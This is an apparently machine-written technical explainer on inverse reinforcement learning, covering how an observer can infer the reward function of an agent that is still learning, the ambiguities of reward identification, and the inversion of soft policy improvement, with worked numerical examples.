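# Inferring other agents' reward functions while they are still training

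## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the agent might do, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL reverses this by inferring the reward function from the behaviour. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) reviews its best-known applications, which include teaching a model helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres and predicting taxi drivers' routes.

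Most of that work assumes that the observed agent has already mastered its task. A smaller line of research, most of it since 2019, drops the assumption and tries to infer the reward function of an agent that is still in training. The agent under observation is then the learner, and whoever watches it and estimates its reward function is the observer. (Older IRL papers often use "learner" for the party that does the inferring, which is the reverse.)

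### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all IRL methods describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s', with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). For a car joining a busy motorway, the state would cover the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the actions would include braking and accelerating. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for one that moves it further away.

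A policy π is the agent's rule of behaviour: π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The discounted return of a run is the sum

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

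Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s', a')].

An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action whose value is the highest attainable. Such a policy normally makes the same choice each time it meets the same state, which fits neither people nor agents that explore. Entropy regularisation is the usual repair. The entropy of a policy in a state, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), is zero when the agent always does the same thing and greatest when all actions are equally likely. Adding τ times this entropy to the reward at every step pays the agent for keeping its options open. If Q now counts the future entropy bonuses as well as the rewards, the best policy is a Boltzmann policy:

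π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how random the agent's choices are. The agent almost always takes the best action when τ is near zero, and chooses almost evenly among actions when τ is high. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) adopted this framework for agents in training because a deterministic policy is incompatible with exploration.

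Economists reached the same formula from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in economists' models, a person always takes the option that is best for them, but the researcher sees only part of what the person sees, so the choices look random. If the hidden influences follow an extreme value distribution, a standard statistical form, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann. A high temperature can therefore mean either that the agent is careless or that the observer lacks information.

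Many methods also simplify the inverse problem by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), so that the observer has to find only the reward weights w. The helicopter's reward had 24 features. The feature expectations of a policy, ψ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) uses the fact that the expected return is then w·ψ(π). An observer can estimate ψ(π) by averaging over recorded runs, without knowing w. But somebody must choose the features beforehand, and no choice of weights can make up for a missing feature.

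### The classical problem

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In the version that Ramachandran and Amir (2007) restate in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer has measurements of how the agent behaves in varied circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell formulated the problem using Markov decision processes. The observer knows everything about the process except the reward function r, and sees either the agent's policy or a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The task is to find an r that makes this behaviour optimal. When the policy is known, r must satisfy a set of inequalities requiring the agent's action in every state to be worth at least as much as each alternative.

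Copying the policy is enough if the aim is only to reproduce the behaviour. But even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a copied policy useless. The reward function still applies after such a change, so the observer can use it to work out a new policy. Sometimes the reward is also of interest in itself, as in models of animal learning or of an opponent at poker.

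The inequalities have too many solutions to identify a single reward. Ng and Russell noticed that a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. An IRL method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the solutions. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed actions are better than the next-best ones by a wide margin. Two probabilistic principles followed within the decade.

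*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which requires a model of the agent to accumulate each feature as often, on average, as the agent does. Of the many probability distributions over paths that meet this requirement, the method takes the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond those needed for the match. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this distribution gives each path a probability proportional to exp(w·f), where f is the sum of the features along the path. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. The observer then looks for the weights w that make the recorded paths most probable, raising a feature's weight when the agent collects it more often than the current weights predict and lowering it when the agent collects it less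 often. All-zero weights no longer fit, because they would make every path equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues fitted weights for 22 road features to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips kept out of the fitting, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the driver's route by distance, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles chance outcomes more carefully by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

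In Bayesian IRL, the observer assigns a prior probability to every candidate reward function and updates it with each observed choice. In the model of Ramachandran and Amir, an action's probability under a candidate reward is proportional to exp(Q∗(s, a)/τ), where Q∗ is the action's value to an agent that behaves optimally for that candidate. A higher temperature τ means the observer trusts the agent's skill less. The prior can include knowledge about the task, for instance that only a few states matter and the rest have rewards near zero. The posterior is too complicated to compute directly, so the method samples from it by a random walk through the space of reward functions. The posterior often has several peaks, so Ramachandran and Amir recommend its mean over its most probable point. Ziebart and colleagues objected that scoring actions one at a time can give equally good paths different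 probabilities. Suppose three routes to a destination are equally good and two of them share their first road. A model of whole paths gives each route a probability of one third, whereas the action-by-action model gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each.

### A three-action example

The smallest useful case has one state and three actions. The actions have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the true weights are w = (2, 1), so the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Because there is only one state, the future is the same whichever action the agent picks. The action values therefore differ by the same amounts as the rewards, and the part they share cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. At τ = 1 the choice probabilities are as follows.

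| Action | Features | Reward | exp(reward/τ) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| a₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

An observer who knows these probabilities, the features and the temperature can run the calculation backwards. Dividing one probability by another removes the denominator that they share, and taking the logarithm removes the exponential:

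w₁ = τ ln(π(a₁)/π(a₃)) = ln(0.665/0.090) ≈ 2

w₂ = τ ln(π(a₂)/π(a₃)) = ln(0.245/0.090) ≈ 1

The third action's features make its reward zero whatever the weights, so it serves as the zero point. If the observer did not know the temperature τ, the same ratios would determine only w/τ, and weights of (4, 2) at a temperature of 2 would fit equally well.

Maximum-entropy IRL reaches the same answer in more steps. The agent's average features per choice are (0.67, 0.24). Weights of zero predict (0.33, 0.33), so the first correction raises w₁ and lowers w₂. As w₁ grows, the model assigns too little probability to a₂, so later corrections raise w₂ to 1. If a Bayesian observer initially considers the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally probable, then seeing the agent choose a₁ seven times, a₂ twice and a₃ once favours (2, 1) by a factor of e⁵, or about 148 to one.

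Real observers have action counts rather than exact probabilities, and rare actions limit the precision of their estimates. After 100 choices, the estimate of w₁ has a standard error of about 0.35, mostly because a₃ is chosen only about nine times.

### When the agent is still learning

Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, is not experimenting, and follows a policy that does not change over time. Because the policy is fixed, the observer can treat all the recorded choices as coming from the same source and multiply their probabilities together. The method can still work when the agent is imperfect. Ramachandran and Amir's own tests included agents whose training had stopped somewhat short of the optimum. But the method does not allow for an agent whose later choices come from a different policy than its earlier ones.

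Classical IRL also assumes knowledge that a learner lacks. According to *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the key assumption is that the agent knows what its actions are worth well enough to select the best one. (A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem like the three-action example, with one state and several options of unknown value.) This assumption allows for occasional slips but not for ignorance of the rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) separates slips from ignorance in a model with one state. The learner follows a Boltzmann policy over its current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true rewards as it gains experience. The policy's temperature accounts for the slips, and the estimates account for the ignorance. A constant temperature alone does not model learning, because an agent that already knew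 the rewards would keep making errors at the same rate forever.

Suppose the learner in the three-action example has had bad luck with a₁ and currently estimates the three rewards as 1, 1 and 0. It chooses the actions with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and the log ratios give weights of (1, 1). These weights describe the learner's estimates, not the rewards that the environment gives. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, argue that without further information such estimates are the only reward-related quantities that actions can reveal. Inferring the true rewards requires an assumption about how the learner learns. Jacq and colleagues, for example, assume that each change of policy is an improvement under the true reward, and infer the reward from the changes.

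However, a learner also gives the observer information about its reward that an expert would not. A perfectly optimal agent in the three-action example takes a₁ every time. From that the observer can conclude only that w₁ is at least as large as w₂ and not below zero, so a₂ could be worth 1.9 or −50. If a learner still tries the inferior actions, the observer can infer from how often it picks each one that it rates a₂ above a₃, and by how much. The observer learns less as the agent picks the best action more consistently. At τ = 0.25 the same agent would pick a₃ about once in 3,000 choices, and Petriconi and colleagues point out that very different gaps between options produce practically the same near-deterministic behaviour. For this reason, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) used the exploration phase as their main source of evidence in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. They proved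 that the accuracy of any reward estimate is tied to how much the learner explores, so a learner that settles quickly provides less evidence.

Where there are many states, mistakes also take the learner to places that an expert avoids. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations and has to get out of them. An observer who saw only polished laps would not learn what to do in a skid. Such evidence can add to expert data as well as replace it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding records from a suboptimal agent to those from an optimal one narrowed the range of rewards that fitted. One bad action is still weak evidence, because the learner may like the result or may not know better, and the observer has to see whether the learner keeps doing it to tell which.

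There are also practical reasons not to wait for the end of training. When several agents learn in the same environment, each has to respond to the others while their policies are still changing. Ramponi and colleagues note that to cooperate or compete with the others, an agent must infer their rewards before they become experts. The same holds when the learner is a person. A film service has to make recommendations to a viewer who is still trying out genres and has not yet discovered that they like thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the problem to become more pressing as personal AI assistants take on tasks that their users have not mastered. An observer who knows the reward can also do better than the learner it was inferred from. Jacq and colleagues imagine a visitor who watches a friend learn an unfamiliar board game but shares no language with anyone who could explain the rules.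 If the visitor can work out from the friend's progress what counts as winning, they can pursue that goal directly instead of copying the friend's play and its mistakes.

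## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

In the three-action example, the observer could work out the weights (2, 1) because there was only one state and one action had a known reward of zero. With several states and no action known to have zero reward, many rewards can produce the same policy, and the observer cannot tell them apart by watching that policy for longer. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the set of rewards that fit a policy, under a given model of how the agent behaves, the feasible set. This set contains more than one reward whether the agent is modelled as optimal, entropy-regularised or Boltzmann. The ambiguity exists even when the policy is fixed and the observer knows it perfectly, so an observer of a learner faces it too.

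### What a fixed policy leaves open

The simplest case is a constant reward, which is the same whatever the agent does. Like the all-zero reward that Ng and Russell noticed, it fits anything an optimal agent does, so more experiments cannot rule it out. The observer can exclude it only by using a different model of the agent. If the observer assumes entropy regularisation, any clear preference implies that the reward varies.

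An optimal agent's behaviour also doesn't determine the offset or scale of its rewards. Adding the same amount c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so it changes no decision. Multiplying every reward by a positive number changes only the unit. For example, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for the same four states lead an optimal agent to the same choices in every possible environment. They call this ambiguity representational and regard it as superficial. They distinguish it from experimental ambiguity, which could be removed by observing the agent in another environment. For a Boltzmann agent with a known temperature, scale is not ambiguous, because doubling all the rewards makes the agent observably more likely to choose the best actions.

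Potential shaping can change a reward much more drastically. It adds g(s) − γE[g(s')] to the reward, where g is any function of the state. Along a run, the added terms form the sum

g(s₀) − γg(s₁) + γg(s₁) − γ²g(s₂) + γ²g(s₂) − …

in which everything cancels except g(s₀). The agent cannot influence the state it starts from, so shaping adds the same amount to the value of every action there.

In an example with two states, A and B, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state. The discount factor γ is 0.5. Under the plain reward, the agent gets 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. Shaping with g(A) = 6 and g(B) = 0 gives the second reward in the table. The last two columns give the action values for an optimal agent.

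| State and action | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Value, plain | Value, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| A, move | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| B, stay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B, move | 0 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under both rewards, an optimal agent goes to B and stays there, even though the shaped reward is higher for staying in A than for staying in B. Shaping raises the values of both actions in A by 6, so the gap between them remains 0.5. An entropy-regularised agent with τ = 1 also behaves identically under the two rewards, moving with probability 0.59 in A and staying with probability 0.79 in B.

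States and actions that the observer never sees add further ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares knowing a policy with seeing trajectories from it. A Boltzmann agent gives every action some probability, so with unlimited data its trajectories show what it does in every state it can reach, and the only added ambiguity is in the rewards for unreachable transitions. An optimal agent follows only its preferred routes, and rewards elsewhere can take almost any value, provided that no detour would give the agent a higher return. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for entropy-regularised agents to much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In these spaces too, the policy determines the reward only up to shaping and changes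 in places that the agent visits with probability zero.

### All the rewards that fit a policy

For an entropy-regularised agent, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole feasible set in one formula. The observer knows the policy π, which gives every action a positive probability, and also knows the transition probabilities, γ and τ. The rewards that fit are then exactly those of the form

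r(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')],

where v can be any function of the state and the expectation is over the state that follows action a in state s. Each v gives one reward, and v is then the agent's value function under that reward: the return, entropy bonuses included, that the agent expects from each state.

The derivation starts from the Boltzmann policy. For an entropy-regularised agent, the value of a state is V(s) = τ ln Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ). The sum is the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which therefore becomes

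π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives τ ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The action value Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + γE[V(s')], so

r(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Every reward that fits the policy therefore has the stated form, with v equal to V.

We still need to show that every choice of v works. Suppose r is defined by the formula for some v. If v is used as the value function, the action values are r(s, a) + γE[v(s')] = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting these into the equation for V(s) gives v(s) + τ ln Σ_b π(b|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this equation has only one solution. Applying the equation to two candidate solutions shrinks the gap between them by at least the factor γ,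 but it would leave actual solutions unchanged, so there cannot be two different ones. Hence v is the value function, and the agent's policy is π.

In the two-state example with τ = 1, setting v(A) = 1.76 and v(B) = 2.46 gives the plain reward, and raising v(A) by 6 gives the shaped one. Setting v to zero gives a third reward, the logarithm of the policy. Its values are −0.88 for staying and −0.53 for moving in A, and −0.23 and −1.58 in B. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this log-policy reward as a particularly simple representative of the set. Under it every state has a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

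The policy alone doesn't provide enough information to determine the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one value of v for each state. This freedom includes the offset, since adding c/(1 − γ) to v in every state adds c to every reward.

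Economists knew of this gap earlier. Kang traces the standard remedy to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. The researcher picks an anchor action, whose reward in every state is known or set to zero by assumption. Applied to the anchor, the formula gives one equation per state, which is enough to determine v. If the observer in the example knows that moving pays nothing, the equations are

0 = −0.53 + v(A) − 0.5v(B)

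0 = −1.58 + v(B) − 0.5v(A).

Their solution is v(A) = 1.76 and v(B) = 2.46, which gives the plain reward. Rawat and Rust report that, more generally, it is enough to know one policy, possibly random, whose expected reward is zero in every state. But behaviour in a single environment cannot test such assumptions, because the same calculation would return the plain reward even if the shaped reward were the true one.

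The temperature τ multiplies the logarithm of the policy, which converts probabilities into units of reward. In state A the log ratio of moving to staying is 0.35, so the agent values moving above staying by 0.35 if τ = 1 and by 3.5 if τ = 10. If the observer does not know τ, the reward's scale is therefore undetermined as well as its shaping, just as the choices in the three-action example determined only w/τ.

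An observer who doesn't know the temperature τ can still learn which policies are better than others. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who assumes the wrong temperature, but is right about everything else, infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly in the same environment. However, the observer can't determine how strong the agent's preferences are. If one agent chooses more consistently than another, it may have larger rewards or a lower temperature, and the observer can't tell which from the two policies alone.

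### Evidence that narrows the set

An action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of what it leads to, and the policy depends only on the total. To separate the two parts, an observer needs to see behaviour under the same reward but with a different discount factor, or in an environment where actions have different consequences.

Observing a second agent with a different discount factor can be enough to tell the two rewards apart. In the two-state example, consider another optimal agent that has the same reward as the first but is more patient, with γ = 0.9. Under the plain reward, this agent still moves to B and stays there. Under the shaped reward, it would stay in A, because staying there for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, whereas moving to B and staying there is worth 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15. An observer could therefore tell from the agent's behaviour which of the two rewards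 is right.

For entropy-regularised agents, the general condition follows from applying the formula of Cao and colleagues twice. Two agents with the same reward and temperature but policies π₁ and π₂ must satisfy

τ ln π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = τ ln π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

for every state and action. These are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to an added constant if the two environments differ enough for the equations to fix one of the value functions up to a constant.

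*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. The test places the blocks I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stacks the resulting rows for all the actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank cannot reach 2n because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour. If the environments differ only in their discount factor, the observer can instead subtract the transition matrix of every other action from that of the first, stack the differences, and check that the rank is n − 1. The two-state example has one such difference, with rows (1,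 −1) and (−1, 1), and its rank is 1, as required.

Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, they compared agents whose moves went astray with different probabilities, and recovered the reward up to a constant. Changing only the discount factor also worked. These experiments used exact policies and transition probabilities. With estimates, the rank alone is unreliable, because two nearly identical environments can have the required rank even when small errors in the policies cause large errors in the recovered reward.

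Observing more agents can supply missing equations, but some rewards cannot be identified however many agents are observed. Rolland and colleagues proved this for environments with an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions. If a farmer enjoys sunny days, that enjoyment adds equally to the value of every action, because no action affects the weather. Economic models often contain such variables. In a model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies by chance, the matrix for two environments had rank 552, short of the 799 required for 400 states.

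Rolland and colleagues could nevertheless recover the firm's reward by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known features: output, remaining capital and investment. The observer then had to find only three weights instead of a separate reward for every state and action, and the two environments determined them exactly. They also determined the offset, because no weighted sum of these features is constant. Known features therefore rule out every shaping term that is not itself a weighted sum of them, but this helps only if the features are right.

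Amin and Singh considered an experimenter who can design the environments for an optimal agent that has a reward for each state. In the first stage, the experimenter arranges the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay in its state or switch to the other one in the pair. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. In the second stage, the agent can stay in a given state or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, a state worth 1/3 is exactly as good as the gamble when α is 2/3. The experimenter narrows down this break-even α for all the states at once by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number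 of states and ε the permitted error. The experiments determine the reward up to offset and scale, unless the true reward is constant.

Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also studied one who can only build walls in a maze. If an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, the observer cannot tell whether it also likes a square y on the way. The observer can test whether the agent prefers a nearby y by adding walls that put x at least eleven steps away and y no more than four. In tests on mazes of 100 squares with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for some square.

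A restriction on the reward can also replace a second environment. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Subtracting the formula for one action from the formula for another removes the reward and leaves

τ ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E[v(s')|s, a] − E[v(s')|s, b]).

Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward fits the policy only if some v solves all these equations, so data can refute the assumption that the reward is state-only. In the two-state example, 0.5(v(B) − v(A)) would have to equal 0.35 in the equation for A and 1.35 in the equation for B, so no state-only reward produces this policy. When a solution exists, it is unique up to a constant under the same rank condition as for two discount factors. The condition fails, for example, if every action leads from one group of states to a second group and back again. Adding c to the rewards in the first group and subtracting c/γ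 from those in the second then changes no decision.

Cao and colleagues also showed that a fixed deadline can help an observer identify the reward. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less future to consider, so its policy changes even though its reward does not. If the observer knows the reward at the end, and the agent's actions differ enough in where they lead, the observer can use the successive policies to identify the reward up to a constant. A learner's policy also changes, but it does so because the learner's knowledge improves, so this result does not directly apply.

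### When the remaining ambiguity matters

An observer rarely needs to know the one true reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask whether the rewards that fit the data would lead to different results in the intended use. The data are sufficient for that use if any two rewards they cannot distinguish lead to the same result. If each of two data sources can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot, combining them always narrows the set of candidates. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, which makes data from several environments more promising. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the agent.

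The ambiguity is harmless if the observer of the two-state agent only wants to compute the best policy for the same environment. Under both the plain and the shaped reward, the best policy is to go to B and stay there. All other policies also rank in the same order under both rewards, because shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given starting state. Skalse and Abate proved that the ranking of policies is also the same under any two rewards that fit an entropy-regularised or Boltzmann agent with known temperature. Data from an optimal agent are enough to find an optimal policy if they show all the optimal actions in every state, but they are usually not enough to rank the other policies, as with the agent that always picks a₁ in the three-action example.

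Ambiguity that was harmless can cause a serious error when the environment changes. Suppose the road from A to B closes, so an agent that tries to leave A stays there. Under the plain reward, an agent in B should remain in B, because A gives no reward and has no exit. Under the shaped reward, it does better to return to A, which gives a reward of −3, and then try to leave forever, receiving 6 for each attempt. This plan is worth −3 + 0.5 × 12 = 3, compared with 2 for staying in B. While the road was open, the agent could receive the 6 only by leaving A, and it lost 3 each time it returned. A smaller change can have the same effect if the shaping is larger. If one attempt in ten fails, returning to A is better under the shaped reward whenever g(A) is above 58.

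The 6 could have been a reward for reaching B, with a smaller reward for a failed attempt. The observed policy contains no information about the reward for failure, because no attempt failed while the road was open. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities if the added term depends on the state reached, as in g(s) − γg(s'). With such a term, the reward for a failed attempt would be 3, and the agent would rightly stay in B. More generally, when a reward depends on the outcome of an action, the policy reflects only the average reward over outcomes.

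Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent chooses right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work similarly. One possible reward gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for a straight step to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for the left. Both rewards average 1 for choosing right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so they produce the same policy. On a grid that is not slippery, the agent only takes straight steps, so it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

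Rewards that produce the same behaviour under one discount factor can also produce different behaviour under another. Suppose an agent can travel to its destination directly or through an intermediate stop. Raising the reward for reaching the stop by 90 and lowering the reward for the next leg by 100 makes no difference at γ = 0.9, because the loss comes one step later and is discounted to 90. At γ = 0.8 it is discounted to 80, so the change makes the detour worth 10 more. Skalse and Abate proved that even an arbitrarily small change in the dynamics or discount factor can cause this problem, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes. Some rewards that fit the old behaviour then disagree about the new situation as strongly as any two rewards can.

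This weakens the case for inferring a reward instead of copying a policy when the environment may change. But the theorem covers the worst case and allows any reward. An observer who has good reason to assume the reward depends on only a few features can rule out many of the problematic candidates.

Evidence from several environments can also make it safe to transfer a reward to a new environment without identifying the true one. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward consistent with two observed experts gives the optimal policy in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would not rule out any more rewards. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The agent's actions do not affect the wind, so no number of experts could identify the reward. But after four experts under different wind distributions, further experts added no information about the reward,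 and a reward fitted to those four produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

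## Recovering a reward from one policy improvement

An observer who knows an expert's policy exactly can recover the reward up to potential shaping. An observer of a learner instead sees a series of policies that gradually improve. Jacq and colleagues, who named this problem "learning from a learner", proved in 2019 that two consecutive policies from such a series can be just as informative as an expert's policy if the learner improves in a particular way.

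The observer assumes that the learner pursues a fixed reward function and that the learner's expected return under it rises while the observer watches. Given the policies π₁, π₂, …, π_K, the observer looks for a reward that explains every change in policy. It then trains on that reward to try to outperform the learner.

### Soft policy improvement

Many rewards would give π₂ a higher return than π₁, so knowing that the policy improved doesn't narrow them down much. The observer needs a rule that links each policy to the one before it. In classical policy iteration, the learner computes the action values of its current policy and then switches, in every state, to the action with the highest value. This rule never lowers the return, but it produces a deterministic policy, which would rule out exploration.

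Jacq and colleagues therefore assumed soft policy improvement, the entropy-regularised version of the same rule. The learner first evaluates its current policy π₁. With the future entropy bonuses included, the action values satisfy

Q₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Q₁(s', a') − τ ln π₁(a'|s')],

where s' is the next state and π₁ chooses the next action a'. The learner then adopts the Boltzmann policy for these values:

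π₂(a|s) = exp(Q₁(s, a)/τ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q₁(s, b)/τ) over all actions b. The values describe what happens if the learner takes action a once and then goes on behaving as before, so they are usually wrong about the learner's future, which will be better than its past. Repeating the two steps brings the policy closer to the optimal one, which is the only policy that equals its own soft improvement. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for training robots, is built on this rule.

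### Inverting the improvement

To work backwards from the policies to the reward, the observer starts by taking the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula and multiplying by τ:

τ ln π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s, a) + f(s), where f(s) = −τ ln Z(s).

The left side depends only on the new policy. The right side is the old policy's action value plus an unknown function of the state.

The next step shows that this unknown function is harmless. Adding f(s) to both sides of the equation for Q₁, and adding and subtracting γE[f(s')] on the right, gives

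Q₁(s, a) + f(s) = r(s, a) + f(s) − γE[f(s')] + γE[Q₁(s', a') + f(s') − τ ln π₁(a'|s')].

This has the same form as the original equation, except that Q₁ + f has replaced Q₁ and the shaped reward r̄ = r + f − γE[f(s')] has replaced r. So τ ln π₂ is exactly the action value that π₁ would have if the reward were r̄. Substituting it into the equation gives

τ ln π₂(a|s) = r̄(s, a) + γE[τ ln π₂(a'|s') − τ ln π₁(a'|s')].

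Because π₁ chooses a', the average of ln π₁(a'|s') − ln π₂(a'|s') over a' is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π₁‖π₂)(s'). It measures how much the learner's behaviour in state s' has changed, and is zero if there was no change and positive otherwise. Moving it to the other side gives the inversion theorem:

r̄(s, a) = τ ln π₂(a|s) + τγE[KL(π₁‖π₂)(s')].

An observer who knows the two policies, the transition probabilities, γ and τ can calculate the right side. The result equals the true reward up to shaping, so it has the same optimal policy.

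The first term is the log-policy reward, under which π₂ would already be optimal. The second term corrects for the learner still improving. Once training has converged, the two policies are the same and the correction is zero.

The theorem leaves all the ambiguity that observing an expert would leave. Shaping the reward does not change any soft improvement, so the true reward and all its shaped versions would produce the same sequence of policies. After the first improvement, observing more of them helps only if the observer has to estimate the policies from limited data instead of knowing them exactly.

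If the true reward depends only on the state, the observer can narrow it down further by looking for a state-only reward and a shaping term that add up to r̄. Jacq and colleagues find them by least squares. They cite an earlier result that this determines the reward up to a constant in deterministic environments, although the states must also be suitably connected, as they must when learning from an expert.

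### Two worked examples

The three-action example has no future rewards, so γ = 0 and the correction disappears. The rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and τ = 1. One soft improvement gives the actions probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whatever policy the learner starts with. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the true rewards minus 2.41. Shaping only adds a constant when there is a single state and γ = 0, so an observer who knows that the third action's reward is zero can add 2.41 to each logarithm and recover the rewards.

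The correction matters in the two-state example, where γ = 0.5, τ = 1 and the learner gets a reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. Suppose the learner starts by choosing actions at random and makes two soft improvements. The last two columns of the table show the rewards the theorem gives for each improvement.

| State and action | True reward | π₁ | π₂ | π₃ | Reward from π₁ → π₂ | Reward from π₂ → π₃ |
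|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.41 | −0.82 | −0.88 |
| A, move | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | −0.48 | −0.53 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| B, move | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.21 | −1.50 | −1.58 |

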